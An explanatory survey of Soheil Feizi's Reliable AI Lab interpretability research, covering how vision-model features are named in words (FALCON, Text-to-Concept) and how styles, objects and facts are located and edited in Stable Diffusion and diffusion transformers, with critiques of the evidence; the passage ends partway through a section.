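# Soheil Feizi's interpretability work on text-to-image and vision models

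## What did Feizi's group want to find out about image models, and why?

Soheil Feizi is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland who works on the reliability of AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, he and members of his laboratory, the Reliable AI Lab, published five papers about the inner workings of image models. Some of these models convert a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use, for instance to sort photographs by what they show. Others, called text-to-image models, produce a picture from a written prompt. Both kinds are neural networks, whose abilities depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on large collections of images rather than by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes and which of its parts are responsible.

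Feizi earned his doctorate at MIT in 2016 and has been at the University of Maryland since 2018, according to the university's *UMD Computer Scientist Soheil Feizi Receives Presidential Early Career Award*. He also founded RELAI, a startup that works on the reliability of AI agents. Interpretability is one of six research themes on his university home page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, along with robustness and the detection of AI-made content. Feizi describes interpretability there as understanding, "localizing and editing knowledge in foundation and generative models". He gave a practical reason for the wider programme in the Science Coalition's profile *Dr. Soheil Feizi* (2025), saying of language models and generative AI, "What matters most now is ensuring they are dependable."

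### The five papers

The earliest two papers appeared at ICML 2023, one of the large yearly machine learning conferences, and concern models that take images in. Such a model computes a vector of numbers for each image, called its representation, and each coordinate of that vector is a feature. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) asked what a given feature responds to, and whether a program could answer in words without a person labelling images first. They called their method FALCON. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) asked whether a simple linear map can carry a model's whole representation into a space where it can be compared directly with words. Neha Kalibhat led the first paper, with co-authors at Capital One and Meta AI, and Mazda Moayeri and Keivan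 Rezaei led the second, with a co-author at Meta AI.

The next paper, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), appeared at ICLR 2024 and moved to text-to-image models. Samyadeep Basu did most of the work during an internship at Adobe Research. The researchers asked where Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, stores its knowledge of a style or an object. They searched with a technique called causal tracing and used what they found to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix. A second collaboration with Adobe, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), followed at ICML 2024, with Basu and Rezaei as equal first authors. This time the researchers asked whether one search procedure could find such places across newer models as well. They named the search LocoGen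 and the accompanying edit LocoEdit.

By then developers were moving to a different architecture, the diffusion transformer. In a survey of its own work, the Reliable AI Lab at UMD (2024) listed as an open question whether these networks localize knowledge the way the older ones do. Arman Zarei led the work on this question, with partners at Adobe and the University of California, Davis. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked which blocks of such a network are responsible for a given piece of knowledge.

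Feizi's work on vision models and his work on text-to-image models are only loosely connected. They share some of the people, a tool named CLIP (explained below), and the aim of tying something inside a network to something a person can name. But the two papers that Basu led study different networks from FALCON and Text-to-Concept, and neither paper cites them. Rezaei, an author of three of the five papers, presents the two lines of work as parts of one programme in his doctoral proposal, *Knowledge Localization, Editing, and Unlearning in Foundation Models* (2025). He describes mapping representations to concepts that people understand, then finding and modifying the layers responsible for a concept.

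### Why they wanted to know

The clearest account of the motives is in Basu's talk slides, *Interpretable Generative AI*, which list three risks of generative models: misinformation, deepfakes and copyright infringement. Basu adds that a model's knowledge goes out of date. A model trained on data from before an election will keep drawing the former president when a user asks for the current one. Retraining a model to remove or update a single item is expensive, so Basu hoped to use interpretability to find "where to edit", meaning the few weights that matter for the item, and change only those.

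The two papers on Stable Diffusion and related models focus mostly on copyright. Their test cases include the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Salvador Dalí, along with characters such as Snoopy and R2D2, which the papers treat as trademarked objects. Van Gogh's paintings are long out of copyright, and Basu uses his style as a stand-in for styles that are still protected. In the impact statement of the ICML 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues give the real case behind this test, in which an artist asks a model's owner to delete the artist's style. They add that, as far as they know, the editing method has no negative consequences for society. That seems generous, since a method that can update which president a model depicts can also make it depict the wrong one.

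In the diffusion transformer paper, Zarei and colleagues add nudity and gore to the list of things a model's owner may want to remove. They also consider personalization, in which a user adds a new subject to the model from a few reference photographs. By July 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards the user. Zarei's doctoral proposal, *Toward Interpretable and Controllable Image Generation and Editing* (2026), treats the localization work as part of a larger effort to make images match what people ask for.

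The reasons behind the two papers on vision models were different, because those models don't generate images. Kalibhat and colleagues argue that people need to understand what a representation encodes before they deploy a model in medicine or other safety-critical settings, and that explanations in words would help them trace a wrong classification to its cause. Moayeri and colleagues start from the problem that nobody can take in thousands of numbers at once.

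The Reliable AI Lab at UMD describes its main aim as scientific: to find out how these models work inside, with the applications as a way to validate the findings. The scientific and practical aims call for different evidence. An artist who wants a style removed needs only an edit that works, and the edit might work even if the explanation of where the model stores the style were wrong.

### From a prompt to a picture

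A user might give a model in the Stable Diffusion family the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", an example from the ICML 2024 paper.

The prompt first goes through the text encoder, a network that turns it into vectors. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector. The encoder then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The encoder that Basu and colleagues study has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and an MLP layer, a small network that processes each token separately.

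Attention works the same way wherever it occurs in these models. Suppose that position $i$ is to receive information from tokens $j = 1, \dots, T$. The layer multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a query matrix $W_q$, which gives a query $\mathbf{q}_i$. It multiplies the vector of each token $j$ by a key matrix $W_k$ and a value matrix $W_v$, which gives a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$. The match between query and key sets a weight,

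$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r=1}^{T} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each receiving position add up to 1. What position $i$ receives is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, after multiplication by one more matrix, the output projection $W_{out}$. So the keys decide how much each token contributes, and the values decide what it contributes. A real layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side.

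In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "house" therefore contains nothing about Van Gogh, while the vector for the last token of "Van Gogh" can contain information from the whole phrase. Both papers led by Basu use this token, called the last subject token. Some other models use a text encoder called T5, where information flows in both directions, so other tokens can also contain information about Van Gogh.

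The image itself begins as random noise. During training, developers take a real image $\mathbf{x}_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

$\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, so that only noise is left at the last step. The denoising network takes the noisy image, the step number and the vectors $\mathbf{c}$ of the image's caption, and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, \mathbf{c}, t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Generating a new image reverses the process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it for a fixed number of steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels.

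At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. With $\mathbf{z}_t$ for the compressed noisy image and $w$ for the strength of the exaggeration, the prediction it uses is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{c}, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{c}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t, t)\big).$$

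This is classifier-free guidance, and it pushes the picture harder towards the prompt than the plain prediction would.

In Stable Diffusion and its larger successor, SD-XL, the denoising network is a UNet with a descending part, a middle and an ascending part. Each part contains residual layers, self-attention layers, in which regions of the image exchange information, and cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. In cross-attention, the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the prompt's vectors. A patch of sky in a partly denoised image can therefore give a high weight to the last token of "Van Gogh" and take in information from that token's value. Every cross-attention layer normally gets the same prompt vectors. The matrices that produce each layer's keys and values, $W_k$ and $W_v$, act only on the text, so they are a natural place to change what the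 layer takes from the prompt.

A diffusion transformer does the same denoising with a plain stack of attention blocks. Among the models Zarei and colleagues study, PixArt-α still takes in the prompt through cross-attention, while FLUX has a separate branch for the prompt alongside the image branch. FLUX's blocks update both branches and mix them in shared attention layers, so the text vectors change as they pass through the network.

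### CLIP and CLIP-Score

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained the two together so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP has three roles in the Maryland papers. FALCON and Text-to-Concept use its shared space of images and text to connect a vision model to words. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to process its prompts. The localization and editing papers use CLIP to evaluate generated images with the CLIP-Score, which is the similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector. If the text is "Van Gogh" and the score drops after an edit, the experimenters treat the drop as evidence that the edit worked.

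CLIP makes it practical to score thousands of images, but a low score can also result from an edit that ruined the picture. Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for style, so they use a separate measure designed for comparing styles.

### What "knowledge" means here

In the text-to-image papers, a model knows Van Gogh's style if it renders that style when prompted to. Earlier studies of memorization found that Stable Diffusion reproduced an exact training image from its caption, and Basu and colleagues infer from this that the weights must hold something of this kind. A "fact" also refers to what appears in the picture, such as which person the model draws when given "the President of the United States". None of the papers depends on the model having beliefs.

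The ICLR paper concentrates on objects, style, colour and action. It leaves out viewpoint and the number of objects because the unmodified model often got those wrong, and an ability can be traced only if the model has it. The ICML 2024 paper covers style, objects and facts. Zarei and colleagues work with six categories: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and sensitive content such as nudity.

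Reading, locating and editing are separate tasks. Reading a representation means saying what its features correspond to. For example, a researcher might find a feature that is high for swirling, thickly painted skies and describe it in words. This shows that the feature correlates with a kind of picture, but not whether anything later in the network uses it.

Locating a concept such as Van Gogh's style requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes what happens in one layer while the picture is forming and checks whether the style disappears or comes back. Text prompts make this convenient because the experimenter can replace "Van Gogh" with "a painting" and leave the rest unchanged. The Reliable AI Lab at UMD notes that isolating a concept this way is harder when the input is an image, and gives that as a reason for studying vision models through their representations instead.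 A successful intervention shows that the output depends on the layer. The papers often describe knowledge as "stored" there, which is a stronger claim, because the layer could also be passing on information that other layers hold.

Editing changes the model's weights, so the effect stays for every later prompt. Basu defines it as "updating a very small fraction of targeted weights" in a model that is already trained. Some edits use fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples, while others are closed-form edits, which use a formula to calculate the new weight matrix directly. To meet the artist's request, either kind of edit has to stop the style from appearing, even under prompts that nobody tried while making the edit, and leave the model able to draw other subjects and styles, such as a house or a Monet.

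## Can the features of a vision model be put into words?

FALCON grew out of an earlier finding about single features, which Kalibhat recounts in *Interpreting Visual Representations and Mitigating their Failures* (2024), a doctoral dissertation under Feizi. Some coordinates of an image representation match distinct physical attributes, and keeping mainly those can shrink the representation by up to 40% with little effect on classification. If a coordinate matches something a person would recognise, a program might be able to name it.

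### From a feature to a few words

One of FALCON's worked examples is feature 10 of a small network that represents each image with 512 features. The network was trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels.

FALCON first runs a large set of varied photographs through the network, here the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. It keeps the images on which feature 10 exceeds a threshold. Kalibhat and colleagues set this threshold sixteen standard deviations above the mean of the representation's values, and they continue only if more than ten images pass. The images kept show komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. A technique called GradCAM then uses gradients to mark the region of each image that drives the feature, and FALCON crops the image to that region.

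CLIP compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and FALCON keeps the five closest captions per crop. It splits them into nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives, and throws out words like "photo" and "background". Each remaining word $w$ gets a score:

$$\text{Word Score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T}\max_p C^{w}_{q,p}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of strongly activating images, and $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is the CLIP similarity between crop $q$ and its $p$-th caption if that caption contains $w$, and 0 otherwise. A word therefore scores high when it appears in closely matching captions for many of the images. For feature 10, the scores are 0.37 for "white", 0.30 for "dog", 0.29 for "shaggy", 0.26 for "coat", 0.20 for "komondor" and 0.16 for "corded".

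A method that reported only the best word would label this feature "white", which describes the pictures accurately but is nearly useless. FALCON's last step addresses this by searching for images on which feature 10 is weak but the other 511 features are similar to those for the komondors. The captions for those images also produce "white" and "dog", so neither word can distinguish feature 10. FALCON drops both and keeps "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Similarly, another feature ends up with "ambulance" and "side" after FALCON compares its images with pictures of ordinary vans.

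The words can also help explain a mistake. If a linear classifier takes the representation as input, each feature's contribution to the chosen class is its value times the classifier's weight for that class. Kalibhat and colleagues show a photograph of a goose that the classifier labeled "wing". The words for the features that contributed most suggest that the classifier had responded to the shape of an aircraft.

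### One feature or several?

Most features are harder to put into words than feature 10. Kalibhat and colleagues write that single features can explain less than 20% of the representation space, a rough figure based on how many features exceed the threshold on more than ten images. That share ranges from 0.68% for a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) trained with labels to 25.6% for one trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method. Some of the features that meet this criterion still have no theme that a person can see, so the share with a usable name must be smaller.

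In a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, also self-supervised, feature 763 is high for fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and feature 1927 is high for morel mushrooms and rockets. Images where 763 and 1927 are both high show only the texture of morels, while images where 763 and 1007 are both high show the patterns of a coral reef. Researchers call a feature like 763 polysemantic. No single word is right for it, because what it indicates depends on which other features are active.

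To find such combinations, Kalibhat and colleagues list the features above the threshold for every image and group the images that share a list. They keep a group if it has more than ten images and CLIP rates those images as similar. This gives 293 interpretable groups for a SimCLR network and 91 for the network trained with labels. The DINO example is convincing, though some of the improvement would happen anyway, since a second condition narrows the set of images. Because CLIP makes the final selection, a group whose images share something CLIP doesn't detect won't count as interpretable.

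### Do the words describe the feature or the pictures?

Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw the crops that strongly activated a feature, the contrasting images and the six top-ranked words. The scoring rule was lenient, counting a word as relevant unless at least 65% of the participants marked it as unrelated. Under this rule, 84% of all the words were relevant, as were 95% of the words ranked first for their feature.

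In a further study of 115 features, participants chose which of three explanations best fitted the strongly activating images without fitting the contrasting ones. They picked FALCON's in 86.4% of cases, MILAN's in 13.5% and Network Dissection's in 0.12%. MILAN is an earlier system that learned to describe image regions from human examples, and Network Dissection matches parts of a network to a fixed list of labelled concepts. The question favoured FALCON, because FALCON had already used contrasting images to remove words that fitted them.

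An outside benchmark runs the test in the opposite direction. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the explanation to a text-to-image model as a prompt, generate 50 images from it, and measure whether the neuron responds. ("Neuron" here means any single unit in a network, including those in earlier layers.) They compare the neuron's activations on the generated images, $A_1$, with its activations on ordinary control images, $A_0$:

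$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a < b].$$

An explanation's score is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more strongly than the control image. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a random one about 0.5. The measure gives sensible results for output neurons, where the right answer is known because each neuron corresponds to one ImageNet class. The right class name scored 0.98 or 0.99, and a random name just under 0.5.

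On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, FALCON and MILAN both scored close to 0.5, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did much better. Kopf and two of the benchmark's other authors also helped create INVERT, which selects its labels by maximising AUC. The benchmark paper acknowledges that this may favour INVERT. It doesn't explain why CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP as FALCON does, also scored much higher than FALCON.

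The results can conflict because a word may describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly without describing what the neuron responds to in general. "Coat" suits the komondor crops, but a text-to-image model given that word alone might well draw a winter coat, which probably wouldn't activate feature 10. Kopf and colleagues criticise human studies like FALCON's more broadly, because the most strongly activating images show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. People who judge words against those images are judging how well the words describe the images, rather than the neuron. CoSy is also limited, because text-to-image models struggle to draw abstract descriptions such as "white objects".

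Kopf and colleagues also switched off FALCON's two filters, which require a minimum number of strongly activating images and require those images to resemble one another. They wanted to test 50 randomly chosen neurons per layer, and with its original settings FALCON accepts fewer than 50 neurons in this network. Without the filters, FALCON had to describe neurons it would normally have excluded. The network was also a poor fit for FALCON because, by Kalibhat's own count, training with labels left very few strongly activating features.

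An appendix to the benchmark also reports results for the original version of FALCON on the 27 neurons it accepts (7 in the network's second layer, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth). FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so the altered settings can't fully explain its lower scores. But 27 neurons from one network are too few to settle how good FALCON's words are. The human studies support the claim that FALCON describes strongly activating images well, but CoSy gives reason to doubt that the same words predict what else will activate the neuron.

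### Translating a whole representation

Text-to-Concept avoids the problem of naming coordinates one at a time. Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet's training images through a vision model $f_s$ and through CLIP's image encoder $f_t$, and look for the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predict CLIP's representation from the model's:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left\|W^{\top} f_s(x) + b - f_t(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

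This is ordinary least-squares regression over the image set $D$. About a fifth of ImageNet's training images are enough to fit it well. CLIP's text encoder can then turn any phrase, such as "red food", into a vector without further training. The cosine between that vector and an image's mapped representation measures how strongly the model's representation of the image matches the phrase.

The model can classify an image by comparing it with the names of several classes. On a task with 17 broad classes, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most models were only slightly better than chance at recognising digits. CLIP also did poorly on digits, but much better than those models.

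Most models beat CLIP at recognising colours, which Moayeri and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP is less sensitive to colour. The evidence is thin. The test used eleven plain swatches, one per colour, so a single swatch moves the score by nine percentage points. In another experiment, on photographs, colours were among the attributes the method predicted least reliably.

That experiment built a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores an image on named attributes and then chooses a class from those scores alone. Moayeri and colleagues used 28 attributes and ten classes, and trained only linear layers on top of a fixed ResNet-50. The classifier reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier gets from the true attribute labels. High accuracy doesn't show that each score measures the attribute it is named after, because 28 scores could separate ten classes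 even if their names were wrong. When checked directly against the attribute labels, the scores had an average AUC of 0.8, which is good but well short of perfect. The named scores did make it easy to see why the classifier mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, since "blue" was the attribute that most favoured "ship" over "truck".

The translation also works from vectors to text. An ImageNet classifier has one vector per class. Moayeri and colleagues mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and used a language model, GPT-2, to produce one word for each. Human judges called the word relevant to the class's images in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. "Relevant" covered anything common in the images, and only 67% of the words, on average, named the main object. For "water tower", one model's vector produced "tower" and another's produced "freeway". "Freeway" may be more useful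 for finding faults, since it suggests that the classifier associates water towers with nearby roads.

### Whose knowledge is it?

All of these results depend on CLIP, so they might reflect information encoded in CLIP rather than in the vision model. For this reason, Moayeri and colleagues restricted the map to an affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which can only recombine what the representation already contains. A more flexible map could change the meaning of its input or learn to do part of the recognition itself.

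The failure on digits supports their view that the map does not simply take on CLIP's abilities. If it did, it should have gained some of CLIP's advantage on digits, but it gained very little. They also trained a map directly to classify ImageNet images. Compared with the map fitted to CLIP, it did about 5% better on tasks close to ImageNet and 11% worse on unrelated ones, which suggests that fitting CLIP's representation preserves more general information than fitting a set of labels.

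Still, the map is fitted to find the combination of the vision model's features that best predicts CLIP's coordinates. If a concept can be read out this way, the representation contains that information in a simple form, but the vision model may not use that combination for anything. The method also can't capture a distinction that the vision model makes but CLIP doesn't, because CLIP's space doesn't represent it.

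Because such a simple map works across different architectures, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that models represent images in relatively similar ways. FALCON offers related evidence from a map that doesn't target CLIP. Kalibhat and colleagues fitted a linear map between SimCLR and MoCo, another self-supervised model, and used its largest weights to transfer words from SimCLR features to MoCo features. The komondor words for SimCLR feature 10 transferred to MoCo features 139 and 417, and they fit the images that activate those features. MoCo feature 139, this time with feature 246, also matches a SimCLR feature about pineapples, so here too a feature's meaning depends on which other features it appears with.

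Kalibhat and colleagues say that vision models learn mostly similar concepts, but their comparison found 676 distinct words for SimCLR and 559 for MoCo, with only 268 in common. A linear map between two models can work well on average and still miss much of what is particular to each.

### Naming the parts of a vision transformer

Both ICML 2023 papers leave the vision model's weights unchanged. FALCON reads feature values, and Text-to-Concept trains a separate map. A later paper from the group, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024), looks more closely at the model's internal workings by examining which parts of a vision transformer supply which part of the final representation.

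The idea comes from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), which does this for CLIP alone. A transformer's final representation is a sum, $z = \sum_i c_i$, in which each $c_i$ is the direct contribution of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. In CLIP, text can describe each contribution straight away because images and text share a space. For other models, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a program that finds the contributions automatically, and then gave each component its own linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space. They train the maps to minimise

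$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top}f_i - I\big\|_F .$$

The first term makes the sum of the mapped contributions point in the same direction as CLIP's representation. The second pushes each map towards a pure rotation or reflection. Such a map preserves lengths, so a component that mainly carries shape and only a little texture still does after the mapping.

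DeiT, a transformer trained with labels, allows a direct check on the translation because its own class vectors identify, without CLIP, the ten ImageNet classes that each component separates most. A single unconstrained map, similar to the one in Text-to-Concept, recovered 8% of those class names, while the separate maps recovered 18.5%. These figures understate the agreement because near misses don't count, but they are low enough to warrant caution about any individual label. The test used single components, which are harder to translate than the whole representation for which Moayeri and colleagues designed their map.

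Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components carry the same property, such as location or colour, and that one component often carries several properties. They therefore rank components by how strongly each is tied to a property instead of giving each a label. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after they replaced the contributions of more than half the layers with averages.

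Balasubramanian and colleagues also used the ranking to intervene on models tested with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers often go by the background. For each model, they chose the ten components most tied to location and least to birds, and replaced each component's output with its average. CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 51% to 74%, and DeiT's from 73% to 82%. But CLIP's accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background had been a helpful clue, fell from 92% to 81%. Replacing the outputs changed the answers in the expected direction, which is better evidence about what the model uses than a matching word would be. This evidence covers only the components' direct contributions, not their effects through later components.

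### Automatic naming since 2024

The reliability of individual labels is still a problem in newer work. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds to the doubts about judging by the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and proposes a more reliable crowdsourced evaluation. It groups FALCON with CLIP-Dissect as methods that need no labelled concepts. Even CLIP-Dissect, which did well in CoSy, can be unstable. In an example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it labels one neuron "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine labels over several rounds, and reports AUCs of 0.98 for a "white stork" neuron and 0.95 for a "killer whale" neuron in a vision transformer.

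In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) crop the images that most activate each neuron, much as FALCON does, and average the crops' CLIP vectors. This gives every neuron a position in CLIP's space, so a user can search a whole network for "watermark" or compare two networks. For example, one ResNet-50 uses a neuron for mop-like features for both komondors and mops, while a more thoroughly trained version has a neuron specific to the dog.

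Dreyer and colleagues also trace how much each neuron matters to a prediction, which FALCON's labels alone don't show. When they examined the class "ox", some important neurons matched none of the prepared labels better than they matched empty text. The researchers had to look at the images, and found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which all happened to appear with oxen in the training data.

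## Where does a text-to-image model hold a style, an object or a fact?

Basu's first search method, causal tracing, came from research on language models. Researchers corrupted a name in a sentence, restored one layer's original activations, and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. In GPT models, this method pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the ICLR 2024 paper and got a different result.

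### Spoiling the prompt and repairing one layer

Causal tracing takes three runs. Suppose the prompt is "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh". In the first run, the model draws the picture normally, and the experimenters record what every layer computes. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. The third run repeats the second, except that at every denoising step they overwrite one layer's activity with what they recorded in the first run. If the style comes back, they call that layer causal.

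The measure is the layer's average indirect effect. For layer $a_i$ and caption $c$,

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{restored}}(a_i), c) - \text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{corr}}, c)\,\big|,$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\text{corr}}$ is the image from the spoiled run and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{restored}}(a_i)$ is the image after the repair. The spoiled image is the same whichever layer the experimenters repair, so in practice they compare layers by the first score alone.

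Basu and colleagues searched 70 layers of the UNet and every block of the text encoder. They used 168 captions for objects in various places, 560 for styles, 560 for colours and 56 for animals doing something, such as running. To define a repair, people looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the ones that fitted the caption. Basu and colleagues then took the layers that passed for all ten prompts and used the lowest average CLIP-Score among them as the threshold for the full set. Ten prompts is a small basis for a threshold, and each attribute has its own threshold, so the number of causal layers for style isn't strictly comparable with the number for colour.

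The causal layers in the UNet were scattered, and their locations differed by attribute. Repairing the first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while repairing the cross-attention layer in the middle part restored only actions. Causal layers were densest in the ascending part. To the researchers' surprise, most cross-attention layers were not causal, even though they bring in the prompt.

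This is hard to read as a map of stored knowledge, because the recording covers every denoising step, and late in the clean run the half-finished image already shows the bicycle or the apple. The activity of a layer that processes this image will reflect the object whether or not the layer's own weights helped produce it. In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Basu and colleagues repaired one residual layer and replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after it, and the right object still appeared. They call the activity of such layers a signature of the object, which seems right, but a signature shows that the object has reached the layer and is little evidence of which weights produced it.

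### The first layer of the text encoder

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where the only repair that worked was at the output of the first self-attention layer for the last subject token. This repair worked for all four attributes. It also worked in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger text encoder.

This result is less surprising because the test favours early layers. The experimenters damaged the input, and the first self-attention layer is the first to process it. After a repair there, every later layer can use the repaired vector, and so can the tokens that follow the name. A repair five layers later comes too late for everything that has already used the damaged vector.

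This doesn't guarantee that the early layers will have the largest effect, though. Each layer adds its output to its input, so some of the noise bypasses the repaired layer and stays in the vector. In GPT models, the same kind of damage pointed to the middle layers instead. The result shows that information about the name passes through this one point early in CLIP's text encoder, but not that the encoder stores Van Gogh's style in its first layer.

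The group's ICML 2024 follow-up limited the finding further. Basu and colleagues ran causal tracing on more models, including SD-XL and DeepFloyd, an open model that uses the T5 text encoder. Neither had a single causal point in its text encoder. In the UNet, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers were causal, and none of DeepFloyd's were strongly causal.

They propose that a single causal point arises only in models that use one CLIP text encoder alone. DeepFloyd uses T5 instead, and SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders. This fits the models they tried, but they tried only a few, and the SD-XL result could have a more mundane explanation. If both encoders read the corrupted prompt, restoring one layer in one encoder still leaves the other sending corrupted vectors to the UNet. Each encoder might then have its own causal point, and the test would miss both.

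### LocoGen: changing the prompt for a few layers

LocoGen reverses the experiment by starting with an uncorrupted model. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the prompt "a painting" and the rest the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture lacks the style, the layers that received "a painting" are the ones that control it.

For a model with $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ neighbours, the program tries every starting layer $j$. With $N$ test prompts $T_i$, and $I_i^{(j)}$ for the image that results from changing the window at $j$, it picks

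$$j^{*} = \arg\min_{j}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\, I_i^{(j)}\big).$$

This rule applies to styles and objects, where a low score means that the style or object is gone. For facts, the changed prompt contains the right answer, for instance "Joe Biden" in place of "the President of the United States", and the program picks the window that gives the highest score with the new prompt. The researchers then look for the smallest $m$ at which some window passes a threshold. Considering only neighbouring layers keeps the search short. With 70 layers and windows of three, there are 68 candidates instead of 54,740. However, LocoGen can't find two distant layers that only matter together.

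| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | from layer 8 | from layer 8 | from layer 7 |
| OpenJourney | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| SD-XL (70 layers) | from layer 45 | from layer 15 | from layer 45 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers were enough. In SD-XL the window was three to five layers, but the paper gives conflicting sizes for individual attributes. The layer numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also ambiguous. An appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, which gives 32 entries for 16 layers, so the meaning of "layer 8" depends on which count is used.

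OpenJourney, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on different images, holds knowledge in the same locations as the original. Basu and colleagues infer that location depends more on architecture than on training data. This inference is weak because OpenJourney inherited its layout from Stable Diffusion. A proper test would use a model with the same architecture trained from scratch on other data.

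In the human evaluation, five people compared 132 pairs of images, each with one image made using the normal prompt throughout and one made using the changed window. They rated the difference from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete removal or replacement). The paper reports a 92.58% verification rate, which is the share of ratings above 1 and so includes even slight changes. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 86.67% for facts, 62.22% for objects and 37.5% for styles. The windows therefore nearly always have some effect, but the effect is usually partial for style, the attribute that matters most to the paper's artist.

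DeepFloyd didn't fit the pattern. A small window of layers controls the attribute in each prompt, but its position depends on the prompt rather than on the type of attribute, so no fixed set of layers controls style. The window starts at layer 12 for Van Gogh's style and layer 16 for Monet's. It starts at layer 12 for the US president and layer 6 for the British monarch.

### Why the two searches disagree about cross-attention

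The ICLR paper found that most cross-attention layers are not causal, but the ICML paper later located control of styles, objects and facts in those same layers. Both findings can be true because the experiments measure different things.

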